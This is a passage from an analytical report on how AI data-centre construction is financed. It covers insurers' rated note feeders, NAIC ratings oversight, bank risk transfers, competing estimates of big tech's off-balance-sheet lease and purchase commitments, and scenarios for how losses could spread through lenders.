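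A credit rating given during construction may not last. In October 2026 S&P warned that data centres could face downgrades because public opposition was leading to moratoriums and cancellations, according to Insurance Journal's *Data Centers Face Downgrade Risk Amid Local Pushback, S&P Says* (2026).

Insurers can also use ratings to reduce the capital charge on a whole fund. If an insurer puts $100 million directly into a private credit fund, it owns a stake in the fund and needs about $30 million of capital. If it instead uses a rated note feeder, that vehicle invests in the fund and issues notes and equity to the insurer. As borrowers repay the fund's loans, the vehicle pays the noteholders first and then the equity holders, as Law360's *How rated note feeders help insurers tap private credit* explains.

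Suppose the insurer buys everything the feeder issues: $80 million of BBB notes, $10 million of BB notes and $10 million of equity. The insurer's capital charge is now about $4.7 million. If the fund loses 15%, the insurer loses $15 million with or without the feeder.

Life insurers invest in many kinds of private credit through feeder funds, so data-centre loans may be only a small part of what these funds own. Moody's warns that the funds' credit risk is untested, according to *Life insurers' fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny* (Rosanes, 2026).

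### What insurance supervisors have done

Each US state supervises its own insurers. State regulators write common rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose analysts assess insurers' investments.

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that the NAIC was reviewing insurers' data-centre holdings and their ratings. According to a source cited by Lucas, the review covers the tenants' credit, the exit clauses in their leases, and the builders' record of delays and cost overruns. These are sensible things to check, especially the exit clauses in short leases without a guarantee.

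The NAIC says its staff can flag a rating and pause its use while state regulators examine it, but can't reject it on their own, and there is a right of appeal. This is a weaker power than Lucas describes, which is that since January 2026 the NAIC has been able to override a rating that differs from its own view by more than three notches. KBRA reports that the planned January start has been delayed. KBRA sells ratings and has an interest in the outcome, but it has little reason to be wrong about the delay.

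If the regulators cut an A+ rating by four notches to BBB, the insurer's minimum capital would rise from $6.6 million to $15.2 million per $1 billion held. The increase is less than one year's extra interest on the Hyperion notes. A cut to junk would raise the requirement much more, so the regulators' power to cut ratings matters most for debt that only just qualifies as investment grade.

Other changes deal with the quality of information about private ratings. NAIC's *Valuation of Securities (E) Task Force* (2025) records two amendments: the report explaining a rating must contain real analysis, and insurers must file it within 90 days of the annual update or a change in the rating. A new task force took over this work in 2026, and NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force* (2026) includes a proposal to update the list of agencies whose ratings count.

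Since January 2025, insurers have also had to use an investment's economic substance to decide whether it counts as a bond, which should stop them from presenting a risky fund stake as a safe bond. The effect has been small so far. Rosanes reports that life insurers moved about $15.4 billion, roughly 0.4% of their bonds, out of the main bond category.

Regulators went further in September 2026, when the NAIC announced checks on ratings, valuations and offshore reinsurance, Rodriguez reports. Insurance Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026) reports that the NAIC also defended state supervision that month against criticism from Senator Elizabeth Warren. In October life insurers were fighting a proposal to change the capital rules for asset-backed securities (St. Clair, 2026, *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments*). If the change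 raised capital charges, data-centre securitisations could become less attractive to insurers.

### How banks stay exposed

Banks sometimes can't sell the construction loans they make, as happened with much of the loan for the Oracle campus in New Mexico. Even after a sale, a bank may still be exposed to the loan. Suppose a bank sells a $500 million piece of a construction loan to a private credit fund and lends the fund half the price. The fund now owes the bank $250 million, secured by that piece of the loan. The bank is much safer than before because it loses money only if the piece falls in value by more than half, but that could still happen if the campus doesn't open or the tenant doesn't pay.

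BIS reports that banks also give funding lines to the vehicles themselves. In a slump, vehicles that can't sell notes will draw on these lines, and the banks will have to lend when they would prefer not to. This risk may not be apparent while a line is unused.

In a significant risk transfer, a bank keeps its loans but pays investors, typically credit funds, to take part of the risk. Suppose a bank has four data-centre loans of $500 million each and normally needs $200 million of capital against them. Investors agree to cover the first $250 million of losses and put up that amount in cash, and the bank pays them a yearly fee. If the bank's regulator counts the other $1.75 billion at a fifth of its size, the bank needs about $35 million of capital and can use the remaining $165 million or so to support new loans.

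The protection can run out quickly if the loans are alike. If one of the four borrowers defaults and the bank recovers half its money, the $250 million loss uses up all the protection the investors provided. If all four campuses depend on Oracle, more losses could soon follow, and the bank would bear them. For the same reason, investors in these deals usually prefer a large pool of unrelated loans, which is hard to assemble from data-centre loans because they are so big and so similar.

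According to press reports in late 2025, Deutsche Bank and Morgan Stanley were each considering transferring some of the risk on their data-centre lending to investors, but neither had announced a completed deal by then. Banks rarely publicise these transactions, so outsiders can't tell how much data-centre risk banks have transferred. Some of that risk may also have returned to banks, since a fund that takes it on may itself have borrowed from a bank.

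### Are lenders paid enough?

The rate on Hyperion's notes is 6.58%, which is 1.08 percentage points above the 5.5% on Meta's 20-year bonds. On the whole debt, that difference comes to about $295 million a year. The two are reasonably comparable because, although the notes fall due in 2049, a few years after the bonds, they are repaid gradually, so lenders get much of their money back sooner.

A one-notch difference in rating can't explain such a gap. If noteholders would lose 40% of their money in a default, an extra 1.08 percentage points would compensate them for an additional default risk of about 2.7% a year (1.08 / 40%). Companies rated A have historically defaulted at a rate of less than 0.1% a year.

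Much of the gap is probably the usual extra yield on private debt, which is harder to sell and takes more work to assess. Meisenzahl and colleagues find that life insurers' private investments pay about 0.8 percentage points more than public bonds. That would leave less than 0.3 points for the risks specific to Hyperion, including the unfinished buildings, the four-year leases and a possible dispute over the guarantee. This seems fair only if Meta's promises are as solid as they look.

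CoreWeave's newest chip loan, which relies on a Meta contract, was expected to yield 7% to 7.5%, or 1.15 to 1.65 percentage points more than Meta's five-year notes. Unlike Hyperion's noteholders, these lenders also depend on a junk-rated company to keep the chips running, so the extra yield isn't large for that risk.

Aldasoro and colleagues find that private credit funds lend to AI firms on much the same terms as to other sectors. Loans to AI firms paid 6.2 percentage points above a standard short-term rate, compared with 6.1 points for other loans. The AI loans had a maturity of 4.7 years, compared with 4.8 for the others, and 46% of them were secured, compared with 48%. The difference in interest was still statistically insignificant when they controlled for the size and terms of the loans and for the borrowers' age and location.

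Lenders treat AI firms as average private borrowers, while shareholders value them as if they will earn exceptional profits. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the profits.

A third possibility is that lenders and shareholders care about different outcomes. A company with a 90% chance of being worth $10 billion and a 10% chance of being worth nothing is worth $9 billion on average, so its shares will be expensive. Someone who lends it $500 million receives only repayment and interest if the company succeeds, and has a 10% chance of losing the whole loan, so an ordinary or even a high interest rate makes sense.

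The similar spreads are therefore only weak evidence that lenders have mispriced AI, though they are better evidence that lenders weren't charging extra for a risk that many of their AI loans share. A fund with loans to 20 unrelated companies can expect a few defaults in a bad year, but if five of its 20 borrowers are AI firms, all five could fail together. A careful lender would want more interest on the fifth AI loan than on the first, but a market-wide average can't show whether any lender asked for more.

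## How much borrowing the usual figures miss

A lender to several AI companies needs to know what else the companies behind its loans have promised to pay in order to price those loans properly. Estimates of technology companies' off-balance-sheet commitments range from $120 billion to more than $3 trillion. When obligations are measured on a basis comparable with bonds, the largest companies' balance sheets probably show about half of their debt-like obligations. Morgan Stanley estimates that seven companies have already recorded about $770 billion of debt and leases, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). Leases that the five hyperscalers have signed but not started would add roughly $800 billion to $900 billion.

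### What each estimate counts

The smallest estimate measures money that investors have already put up. In December 2025 the Financial Times found that technology companies had moved more than $120 billion of data-centre spending into special-purpose vehicles. This took about eighteen months, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom* (2026). The total includes equity as well as debt, according to Fudzilla's *Big Tech hiding AI debt* (2025), so the amount borrowed was smaller.

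The other estimates measure promises to pay later. Moody's figure of $969 billion covers all the rent the five hyperscalers had committed to at the end of 2025. About $307 billion of that was for leases that had already started, which the companies record as liabilities. Only the other $662 billion was missing from their balance sheets.

By July 2026 Moody's put the figure at $1.2 trillion, including more than $820 billion for data centres under construction, according to Ma (2026) in *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can't last forever*. Ma describes the whole amount as off-balance-sheet, but the remaining $380 billion or so may again be rent on leases already in the accounts, because the proportions are close to those in Moody's earlier report.

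Nikkei's total of $1.65 trillion includes chips and servers that the five companies have ordered but not received, according to *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn*. Ma compares this total with $1.35 trillion of debt on the companies' books. The $1.35 trillion seems far too high for debt, since Morgan Stanley found only $770 billion at seven companies, even with leases included. Nikkei probably counted all liabilities, including unpaid tax and suppliers' bills.

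9fin includes purchase and supply commitments and adds Nvidia and SpaceX. The $2.7 trillion it counts is 77% of everything these companies owe or have promised. Bloomberg counted nearly $2.4 trillion in the summer, the figure in The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*, and more than $3 trillion by October.

The Federal Reserve published its own count in November 2026. Lichtenberg reports that the Fed found more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. The Fed warned that these amounts are undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt.

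Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the Fed's total from the seven companies' filings for dates near 30 June. The result was $3.18 trillion:

- $1.93 trillion of purchase and supply contracts
- $1.14 trillion of leases yet to start
- $115 billion of guarantees, counted at their maximum.

Guarantees were only about 4% of the total. Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee for the Ohio campus came too late to be counted, and including it would raise the share to about 7%.

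| Estimate | Companies | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, December 2025 | mainly Meta, xAI, Oracle and CoreWeave | debt and equity in vehicles | over $120bn |
| Moody's, end of 2025 | five hyperscalers | rent on all leases, started or not | $969bn |
| Nikkei, mid-2026 | five hyperscalers | leases not started, undelivered chips and servers | $1.65tn |
| 9fin, summer 2026 | five hyperscalers, Nvidia, SpaceX | leases not started, purchase and supply commitments | $2.7tn |
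| Morgan Stanley, August 2026 | seven companies | off-balance-sheet commitments | about $3tn |
| Federal Reserve, mid-2026 | five hyperscalers, Nvidia, Broadcom | leases not started, take-or-pay contracts, guarantees | over $3tn |

### The latest filings

Leases that haven't started are the largest debt-like part of these totals. The five hyperscalers had $231 billion of them at the end of 2024 and $662 billion a year later. Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026) put the total above $700 billion in March 2026, after Microsoft and Meta had each added nearly $50 billion in a quarter. By 22 November the total was about $1.3 trillion, according to Sean, who added up the companies' latest filings.

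The table gives mid-year figures. The total and Oracle's figures come from 中财网's *AI数据中心热潮下巨头背负1万亿租赁重压* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Microsoft's come from the trade site btw.media, and Alphabet's from its quarterly report (Alphabet, 2026). The figure for Meta and Amazon is the total minus the other three companies' figures.

| Company | Leases not yet commenced | Due to start | Length |
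|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $329.1bn | fiscal 2027–2033 | 1–20 years |
| Oracle | $260bn | fiscal 2027–2029 | 15–19 years |
| Alphabet | $85.2bn | 2026–2031 | 1–26 years |
| Meta and Amazon together | about $415bn | varies | varies |
| Total | about $1.09tn | | |

Microsoft's lease commitments more than tripled in one fiscal year, from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion. This increase doesn't show up in its bond sales, because it sold no public bonds from 2024 to August 2026. Its total debt fell over that time, according to *消失”的万亿债务* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Its landlords have been borrowing instead. Some of the leases still depend on contractual conditions, according to btw.media, so Microsoft may not end up owing the whole amount.

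Microsoft has also changed an accounting estimate, which lowers its reported capital spending. From July 2026 it assumes that data centres and offices last 25 years instead of 15. A 15-year lease then covers only 60% of a new building's assumed life, so it is less likely to count as a finance lease. Microsoft includes finance leases in its capital spending but leaves out operating leases, even though it uses the buildings and pays rent in both cases. The trade publication CFO Dive reports that Microsoft's capital spending forecast for calendar 2026 fell from about $190 billion to about $175 billion, largely because of this change.

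Alphabet's leases that were signed but had not yet started grew by 53.2% between June and September, which would bring them to about $131 billion. Meta's grew by 27.5% in the same quarter, after it signed $68 billion of data-centre leases in July.

中财网 considers Oracle's risk the most concentrated. Oracle's commitments on leases that have not yet started are nearly seven times the lease liabilities it has recorded. Oracle warns that its leases may not match its customers' contracts. If it rents a campus for 15 years and the customer signs up for five, Oracle has to find someone to pay for the other ten.

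With growth this fast, a total can be badly out of date within months. In August, 虎嗅网 put the five companies' uncommenced leases at $831 billion, while 中财网 put them at $1.09 trillion. 虎嗅网's figure probably comes from spring filings, because the same article gives Meta's stake in Hyperion at its March value.

### What the rent is worth today

All these lease totals add up payments over many years without discounting them. A bond appears in the accounts at roughly the amount borrowed, without future interest. If a company sells $10 billion of 15-year bonds at 5%, it will pay $17.5 billion in total, but it reports a debt of about $10 billion. Comparing undiscounted rent with bonds therefore makes the leases look too large.

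Suppose the hyperscalers paid Moody's $662 billion in equal yearly amounts over 15 years, or $44.1 billion a year. At a 5% discount rate:

Present value = $44.1bn × [1 − 1.05⁻¹⁵] / 0.05 ≈ $458bn

Adding the discounted rent would increase the companies' adjusted debt by about 78%, compared with the 113% that Moody's got from the undiscounted rent.

The result depends on when the companies pay, and most of them give only a range of dates.

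| If the companies pay $662bn in equal amounts | Value today at 5% |
|---|---|
| over 4 years, starting in a year | $587bn |
| over 15 years, starting in a year | $458bn |
| over 15 years, starting in three years | $416bn |
| over 20 years, starting in a year | $412bn |

The last three rows are more realistic for most data centres. Applying the two 15-year schedules to the latest total of $1.3 trillion gives $902 billion and $818 billion. These two figures are the basis for the estimate that balance sheets show about half of the companies' debt-like obligations.

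That estimate could also be too low, because the totals leave out optional renewals. For example, they include Meta's first four years of rent at Hyperion, but not the roughly $49 billion it would pay if it stayed for the other 16. On the other hand, the rent includes the cost of some short leases and other property that has little to do with AI.

### Orders for chips are not loans

Purchase commitments make up about 60% of Cape Fear Advisors' total, but there is little reason to count most of them as debt. A borrower has already received money that it must repay, whereas a company that has ordered $10 billion of chips gets them only when it pays. If it sells bonds to pay for them, the bonds replace the order, so adding today's orders to a forecast of future bond sales would count the same chips twice.

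Alphabet had $707 billion of these commitments at the end of June, more than a third of the total and seven times its long-term debt. Most of this secures future production of equipment for its data centres, which Alphabet expects to use by 2030. Analysts' forecasts of its capital spending presumably already include much of the $707 billion. The figure also includes content licences, which are unrelated to building data centres.

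Some of Alphabet's energy contracts resemble debt. They run for up to 26 years, require it to pay for a minimum amount of energy, and charge substantial fees for leaving early. A developer could borrow against such a contract much as it would against a lease.

Even an ordinary order can cause a loss if the buyer can't cancel it. If a company orders $10 billion of chips and demand collapses before delivery, so that the chips are worth only $4 billion when they arrive, the company has lost $6 billion. These orders therefore matter to a lender, but the amount at risk is the possible fall in value, which is usually less than the full price.

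The totals are also hard to compare, as Sean points out in *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (2026). Alphabet counts only contracts with more than a year left to run. Meta's quarterly note, *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), gives $237.67 billion of non-cancelable commitments, both short-term and long-term. A contract that ends in nine months would be included in Meta's total but not in Alphabet's.

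Including suppliers creates another overlap, because some of the same money is counted twice. Cape Fear Advisors' total includes $279 billion that Nvidia has committed to spend on supplies and capacity. If Microsoft orders $10 billion of chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia orders $3 billion of components to make them, the total rises by $13 billion, even though Microsoft will pay only $10 billion and Nvidia will pay its suppliers out of that.

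### Revenue to set against the commitments

The major cloud providers also have signed contracts from their own customers, worth about $2 trillion according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla*. This is more than the undiscounted rent on all the leases that haven't started, which is a good reason not to treat the commitments as a bet on finding customers.

However, OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than half of those orders. OpenAI expects to spend far more cash than it takes in until 2030, so it can pay for its orders in full only if investors keep funding it or its revenue grows even faster than planned. The cloud companies also have to pay for chips, electricity and staff before they can use the revenue from these orders for rent.

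The contracts would help least in a slump, when the hyperscalers could lose much of this revenue and still owe the rent.

### Three entries for one building

Adding up different kinds of obligation can count the same campus several times. At Hyperion, Beignet Investor owes $27.3 billion to its noteholders, Meta owes $12.3 billion of rent, and Meta's guarantee starts at about $28 billion. These add up to almost $68 billion for a campus that costs $27 billion to build.

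Beignet will repay its notes largely out of Meta's rent or guarantee payments, so adding the notes to Meta's promised payments counts much of the same money twice.

The Fed's method includes the rent and the guarantee but not the notes. This gives a reasonable maximum for Meta, because Meta could pay four years' rent and then leave a campus that had lost its value. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the rent and the guarantee both depend on the same tenant. They shouldn't be added to an estimate of the vehicles' debt.

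Lenders have begun to securitise data-centre loans, pooling them and selling the pools in tranches to asset managers and pension funds, according to Quinn Emanuel. Adding the total for these securities to the total for the original loans would count the same borrowing twice.

### How to count each dollar once

Two separate lists would avoid most of these problems. The first would record each loan or bond once, under the name of the company that legally owes it, at the amount still outstanding. It would leave out rent, orders and guarantees, because nobody has lent money under them. It would also leave out a bank's loan to a private credit fund, because the fund has already lent that money to someone on the list.

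For Hyperion, the first list would have one entry, Beignet's $27.3 billion. A list for the whole industry is harder to complete. According to Lichtenberg, the Fed's estimate for advanced computing is over $1.1 trillion of public debt, and the Fed finds the full amount harder to work out because other deals are private. Adding Hepp's estimate of $200 billion of private credit gives about $1.3 trillion. Adding his figures for project finance and chip loans would bring the total to nearly $1.6 trillion, but the Fed's total probably already includes some of that debt.

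The second list shows who would ultimately bear a loss, which depends on what goes wrong. In the invented example from earlier, a $10 billion campus is funded with $1.6 billion from a fund, $400 million from the hyperscaler and an $8 billion loan. The hyperscaler owes $4.4 billion in rent over four years, and we assume it also guarantees that the campus will be worth at least $8 billion when it leaves. The loan, the rent and the guarantee add up to $20.4 billion, about twice the cost of the campus.

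Suppose the hyperscaler leaves after four years, when the campus has fallen in value by $7 billion, to $3 billion. The vehicle still owes the full $8 billion.

| | Hyperscaler loses | Fund loses | Lenders lose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It pays the guarantee in full | $5.4bn | $1.6bn | nothing | $7bn |
| It can pay only 40% of the guarantee | $2.4bn | $1.6bn | $3bn | $7bn |
| It never gave a guarantee | $0.4bn | $1.6bn | $5bn | $7bn |

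The total is the same in every row because the contracts affect only how the loss is shared. The table excludes rent because the hyperscaler got the use of the campus in return.

A similar table for Hyperion would show Meta bearing most of the loss, and one for a building that QTS leases to Microsoft would show more of it falling on QTS and its bondholders, who have no guarantee from Microsoft. In both cases, the legal borrower is a poor guide to who would lose money. Nobody outside the deals can draw up such a table for the whole industry, because too many of the contracts are private.

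### What no public total includes

Companies that sell debt privately don't have to publish their loan agreements, so outsiders often can't see when a loan must be repaid, which events let the lender demand early repayment, or what the tenant has to do before rent starts. According to project finance lawyers cited by Quinn Emanuel, many data-centre loans depend on payments that tenants haven't started making. A borrowing total can include such a loan in full without showing how much work remains before rent starts.

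The lending funds' own debts are also hard to see. If a fund borrows $250 million from a bank to buy a $500 million loan, the first list should count only the $500 million. But the bank loan still matters because it determines whether the fund has to sell in a hurry and how much of a loss reaches the bank. No public source links what a particular fund owes banks to the data-centre loans it holds.

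Guarantees can grow a lot between reports. Alphabet had guaranteed $48.0 billion of other companies' data-centre rent by the end of September 2026, up from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025, according to *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026). It had promised another $27.7 billion in guarantees that it had not yet signed. If a tenant defaults, Alphabet pays the rent and takes over the space, so it would have data-centre space to use even if it had to pay the full amount.

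Alphabet reports these amounts, but a private company that guarantees its partner's loan may never have to report the guarantee. Alphabet's quarterly report also includes a promise to invest up to $20 billion in a private company by 2030 if that company meets certain targets. That promise doesn't fit any of the Fed's three categories.

Contracts that a customer can cancel are also easy to miss. In June 2026 Alphabet signed a short-term lease with $5.8 billion of payments that it can't avoid. This may be Google's agreement to rent chips from SpaceX. The minimum under that agreement would be about six months of payments, or $5.5 billion, compared with about $30 billion over the full term.

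More than one lender may also rely on the same asset. Suppose a subsidiary owns $1 billion of chips and borrows $800 million against them. Its parent then pledges its shares in the subsidiary for a $300 million loan. Both lenders have security, but the shares pledged to the second lender are worth at most $200 million, and nothing if the chips lose a fifth of their value. US lenders usually register their claims on equipment publicly, but the notices don't have to give the loan amounts.

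Finally, the large totals leave out most private companies. Cape Fear Advisors lists six parties at the PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio, and only one of them, Nvidia, is among the Fed's seven companies. The Fed's count leaves out OpenAI's rent, SB Energy's construction costs and the planned power plants. If OpenAI fails, Nvidia's guarantee would require a company on the Fed's list to cover some of those costs.

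### Demands for better disclosure

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, makes the strongest demand. Its *Require Full-Deal Transparency* calls on the US government to stop public companies from using special-purpose vehicles to hide data-centre investments, or else to investigate the terms fully. A ban would be difficult to write because some vehicles transfer risk from a technology company to an investor who wants it. Publishing the terms would address the problem more directly.

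In January 2026 four US senators asked regulators to investigate the AI industry's growing reliance on debt. In their letter, which Quinn Emanuel quotes, they complained of "complex and opaque debt markets" and warned of losses that could set off a wider financial crisis. Bondholders sued Oracle the same month, alleging that its documents for an $18 billion bond sale were materially false and misleading. The allegation is unproven, but a lawsuit can force a company to produce contracts that investors would otherwise never see.

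Some accounting experts also worry that the vehicles resemble an old problem. The accounting scholar Shivaram Rajgopal told Khaleej Times, "I thought we had solved the off-balance-sheet problem". Meta declined to comment for that article. Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle didn't immediately reply when Lichtenberg asked them about the Fed's figures.

Defenders of the companies say that the companies follow the rules and publish the totals. The Next Web's *Five tech giants are hiding $1.65tn in AI debt* quotes the analyst Gil Luria as saying that "Enron’s crime wasn’t having special purpose vehicles" but "hiding them." This is a good answer to an accusation of fraud, but a weaker one for an investor who wants to know what one campus could cost, since a company can disclose every total without explaining how the contracts interact.

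Disclosure has improved a little without new rules. Meta's report for September 2025 described its Hyperion guarantee but didn't mention how the company had accounted for it. The year-end report added that Meta had recorded no liability because a payment wasn't probable. The Fed's November 2026 financial stability report was the first of its last six to include a section on data-centre borrowing.

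US accounting rules still allow companies to treat similar promises differently. Alphabet records its guarantees of other tenants' rent on its balance sheet as credit derivatives, at their estimated market value, while Meta records nothing for its guarantee at Hyperion. The FASB's research project could lead to more consistent treatment, but the board must first decide whether to propose any rules. The SEC's May 2026 call for clearer disclosure was a staff request.

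More modestly, Gonzales and Drake want investors to see any large change in what a company expects to pay under a guarantee, even when the company doesn't have to record it as a liability.

A timetable of payments would help too. According to Sean, Amazon already splits its uncommenced leases by year in its table of commitments. If the other four hyperscalers did the same, investors could calculate the present value of the $1.3 trillion without guessing when the rent is due.

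## How losses could spread, and how far

If AI revenue fell far short of forecasts, data-centre lenders could start losing money within months where a tenant went bankrupt, but it could take years where a healthy hyperscaler didn't renew its lease. Central banks mostly expect banks to survive the direct losses, but are more worried about insurers, pension funds and investment funds, which often own AI companies' shares as well as their debt.

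### What could start a slump

AI revenue could grow and still disappoint investors. Analysts expect earnings per share at the technology companies in the S&P 500 index to grow by about 45% a year for three to five years, according to a letter by Lagarde (2026), president of the European Central Bank (ECB). At that rate, earnings would triple in three years and grow more than sixfold in five. A company that only doubled its earnings in three years would be doing very well by ordinary standards, but its shares might still fall sharply.

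Lagarde says that a cheaper open-source model, for example, could force AI companies to cut their prices, or shortages of energy, chips or grid connections could hold back their growth. Customers may also be slow to adopt the technology. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* cites studies in which AI often saves 20% to 50% of the time a task takes. But estimates of the gain in productivity growth across the economy are below 1%, because companies find it hard to build AI into their work on a large scale.

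AI laboratories and neoclouds would probably run short of money first, because many of them pay their bills with investors' cash. Frost and colleagues calculate that other AI firms supplied 55.2% of the investment in AI firms between 2021 and 2025. A laboratory's backers could therefore be cutting their own spending just when the laboratory needed more money from them.

### When a weak tenant fails

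A hypothetical campus costs $1.25 billion. The developer puts in $250 million and borrows $1 billion at 7%. A neocloud pays net rent of $110 million a year, well above the $70 million of annual interest. A slump then bankrupts the neocloud, and six months later the developer finds a new tenant who will pay only $66 million a year.

The new rent nearly covers the interest, so the lender could wait for the market to recover. The larger problem comes when the loan falls due and the developer has to refinance it. If new lenders charge 9% and want rent of at least 1.3 times the interest, they will lend only about $560 million. Suppose the developer can't find the other $440 million, and the lender takes the campus and sells it for $660 million to a buyer who wants a 10% return. The developer loses its whole $250 million and the lender loses $340 million.

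Whether a developer defaults therefore depends heavily on when its loan falls due. A developer with five years left might never default, while one whose loan falls due in the middle of the slump probably would. Central banks often cut interest rates in a downturn, which makes refinancing easier, but they may have less freedom to do so this time. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, describes rising inflation, worldwide rate increases and market expectations of more.

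A guarantee like Google's for Fluidstack would cover some of the old rent after the neocloud failed. A shortage of computing space would also help, since the developer might then find a tenant willing to pay the full $110 million. If one badly run neocloud failed in a strong market, it would do little damage outside its own deals. But in a general slump, several landlords would need tenants at once, and a guarantor such as Nvidia would be losing sales while it paid claims.

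Oracle falls between the weak tenants and the strong ones. It is rated one notch above junk, so a downgrade could cause losses even if Oracle never missed a payment. The main investment-grade bond indices generally drop a company once two of the three big rating agencies rate it junk, and funds that follow the indices then have to sell its bonds. Oracle has about $117 billion of bonds in those indices. Forced sales on that scale would raise Oracle's borrowing costs and probably its landlords' too.

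### When a strong tenant leaves

A hyperscaler that no longer wants a campus has to keep paying rent until the lease ends. At Hyperion, Meta can't leave before 2033. The lenders know that date years ahead, and by then they will have received all the rent Meta promised for the first four years.

In the table below, each vehicle still owes $1 billion when its tenant goes, and the campus is worth $660 million.

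| What happens | How much warning lenders get | Who bears the $340m shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| A neocloud fails and nobody has guaranteed its rent | perhaps a few months | the lenders |
| A hyperscaler leaves after guaranteeing the campus's value | years | the hyperscaler |
| A hyperscaler leaves without having given a guarantee | years | the lenders |

Lenders without a guarantee can use the warning to demand faster repayment in a new loan or to look for a buyer, though everyone else can see the same date coming. Lenders with a guarantee have less reason to worry. The guarantees at Hyperion and El Paso start at about $41 billion combined, less than five months of Meta's profit at its early 2026 rate. Meta would owe that much only if both campuses became worthless before the guarantees had shrunk.

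Hyperscalers can do more immediate damage by not signing new leases. Developers have bought land and reserved power for tenants they expect to sign, some with borrowed money. A hyperscaler could stop signing within a single quarter without breaking any contract. If it also left finished campuses, the extra empty space would push down rents even for landlords who had never dealt with it.

The ECB warns that if earnings disappoint, companies would gradually have to show all their AI borrowing in their accounts, and their debt ratios and credit ratings would get worse (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*).

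This is partly right, but most of the leases now missing from balance sheets will appear there when the buildings open, however well AI does. Disappointing earnings would make those liabilities harder to pay. They would also make payouts on some guarantees probable, and companies would then have to record them.

### Markdowns and forced sales

Lenders can report a loss before a borrower defaults. A private credit fund regularly estimates what its loans are worth, and it should lower the estimate when a tenant looks financially weak. The consequences depend mainly on whether the fund itself has borrowed.

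Suppose a fund owns $10 billion of loans, half paid for with its investors' money and half with money borrowed from banks. A quarter of its loans are to data centres, and it marks those down by 34%, the lender's loss in the example above. That costs $850 million and reduces the investors' money from $5 billion to $4.15 billion. The banks allow the fund to borrow at most 1.1 times its investors' money, so:

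Loans to sell = borrowing − (limit × investors' remaining money) = $5bn − (1.1 × $4.15bn) ≈ $435m

If nervous buyers also push down the value of the fund's other loans by 5%, the investors' money falls to about $3.8 billion and the fund has to sell nearly $850 million of loans. It will try to sell those buyers still want, such as a loan to a healthy dental chain. A loss on data centres can therefore raise borrowing costs for companies that have nothing to do with AI.

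If the fund hadn't borrowed, marking down its data-centre loans would cost its investors 8.5% of their money, but it wouldn't have to sell anything. Even the indebted fund could avoid a sale if its investors put in more money or the banks raised the limit, which banks often prefer to a fire sale.

A default by one borrower could also hit several funds together. *AI disruption in private credit* (2026), a BIS bulletin, finds that a few large business development companies (BDCs) share a pool of borrowers. BDCs are US funds that lend mostly to medium-sized businesses and are open to individual investors. The bulletin covers about $115 billion of their loans to software companies, roughly a fifth of what BDCs have lent. Interest margins on their lending have narrowed, leaving less income to absorb losses, but the researchers think low borrowing and good security may limit the damage.

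The Fed's November 2026 stability report found that business development companies (BDCs) were still restricting savers' withdrawals and that more money was leaving them than coming in, according to 第一财经's *美联储重磅报告* (2026). That leaves them with less to lend to developers.

Life insurers are under less pressure to sell unless a note is downgraded to junk. That downgrade would sharply raise the capital they must hold against the note, and insurers that owned it might all want to sell in the same month.

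Shares could spread the loss even faster than loans. Lagarde expects an AI slump to reach the euro area mainly through falling share prices and market contagion, since its institutions hold little AI debt so far. According to 第一财经, the Fed found that hedge funds were borrowing more relative to their size than at any time since the Fed's data began in 2013, and that a small number of funds accounted for much of the borrowing. A hedge fund that loses money on AI shares may have to sell government bonds to repay its lenders.

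Tobias Adrian, who heads the International Monetary Fund's work on capital markets, is most worried about debt taken on by both borrowers and the investors who fund them. "There's leverage by the borrowers and there's leverage by the investors," he told an ECB conference, according to ChannelNews' *AI boom sparks warning from top economists as financial risks mount*. A data-centre campus with a large loan is riskier when the fund that made the loan has also borrowed.

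### When banks pull back

The banks that lent to the invented fund are fairly safe, because their $5 billion is backed by loans still worth about $8.8 billion after both markdowns. But even if a bank is confident of being repaid, it may cut the fund's credit line when it comes up for renewal. The fund would then have to turn away developers who need to refinance.

The largest US bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the AI industry. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), the Fed's definition covers large technology firms, data-centre developers, AI vehicles, private credit funds and power companies. A 5% loss would cost the banks about $50 billion, a little less than JPMorgan alone earned in 2025. A 20% loss would seriously hurt the whole group, but it would require defaults well beyond the neoclouds and weaker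 developers.

The Fed says the banking system is sound and resilient, and that banks' capital is close to its highest level on record. But banks still have large unrealised losses on fixed-rate assets, which would grow if long-term interest rates rose. A bank could therefore be dealing with losses on old bonds at the same time as it is worried about data centres.

In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that about 10% of US banks and 30% of European ones would see their capital ratios fall by more than one percentage point if non-bank lenders drew all their bank credit lines while the banks' existing loans to them became riskier. Most banks could bear that. The estimate covered all kinds of non-banks and was not specific to AI.

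### When construction stops

A half-built campus is particularly exposed, because its developer needs new money every month. Construction lenders can usually refuse the next payment if the tenant has failed or the project has broken some other condition. The contractors then leave, and the lenders are left with an unfinished building as collateral that earns nothing. Some deals have better protection. At Hyperion, Meta has promised to cover large cost overruns and to start paying rent on a fixed date.

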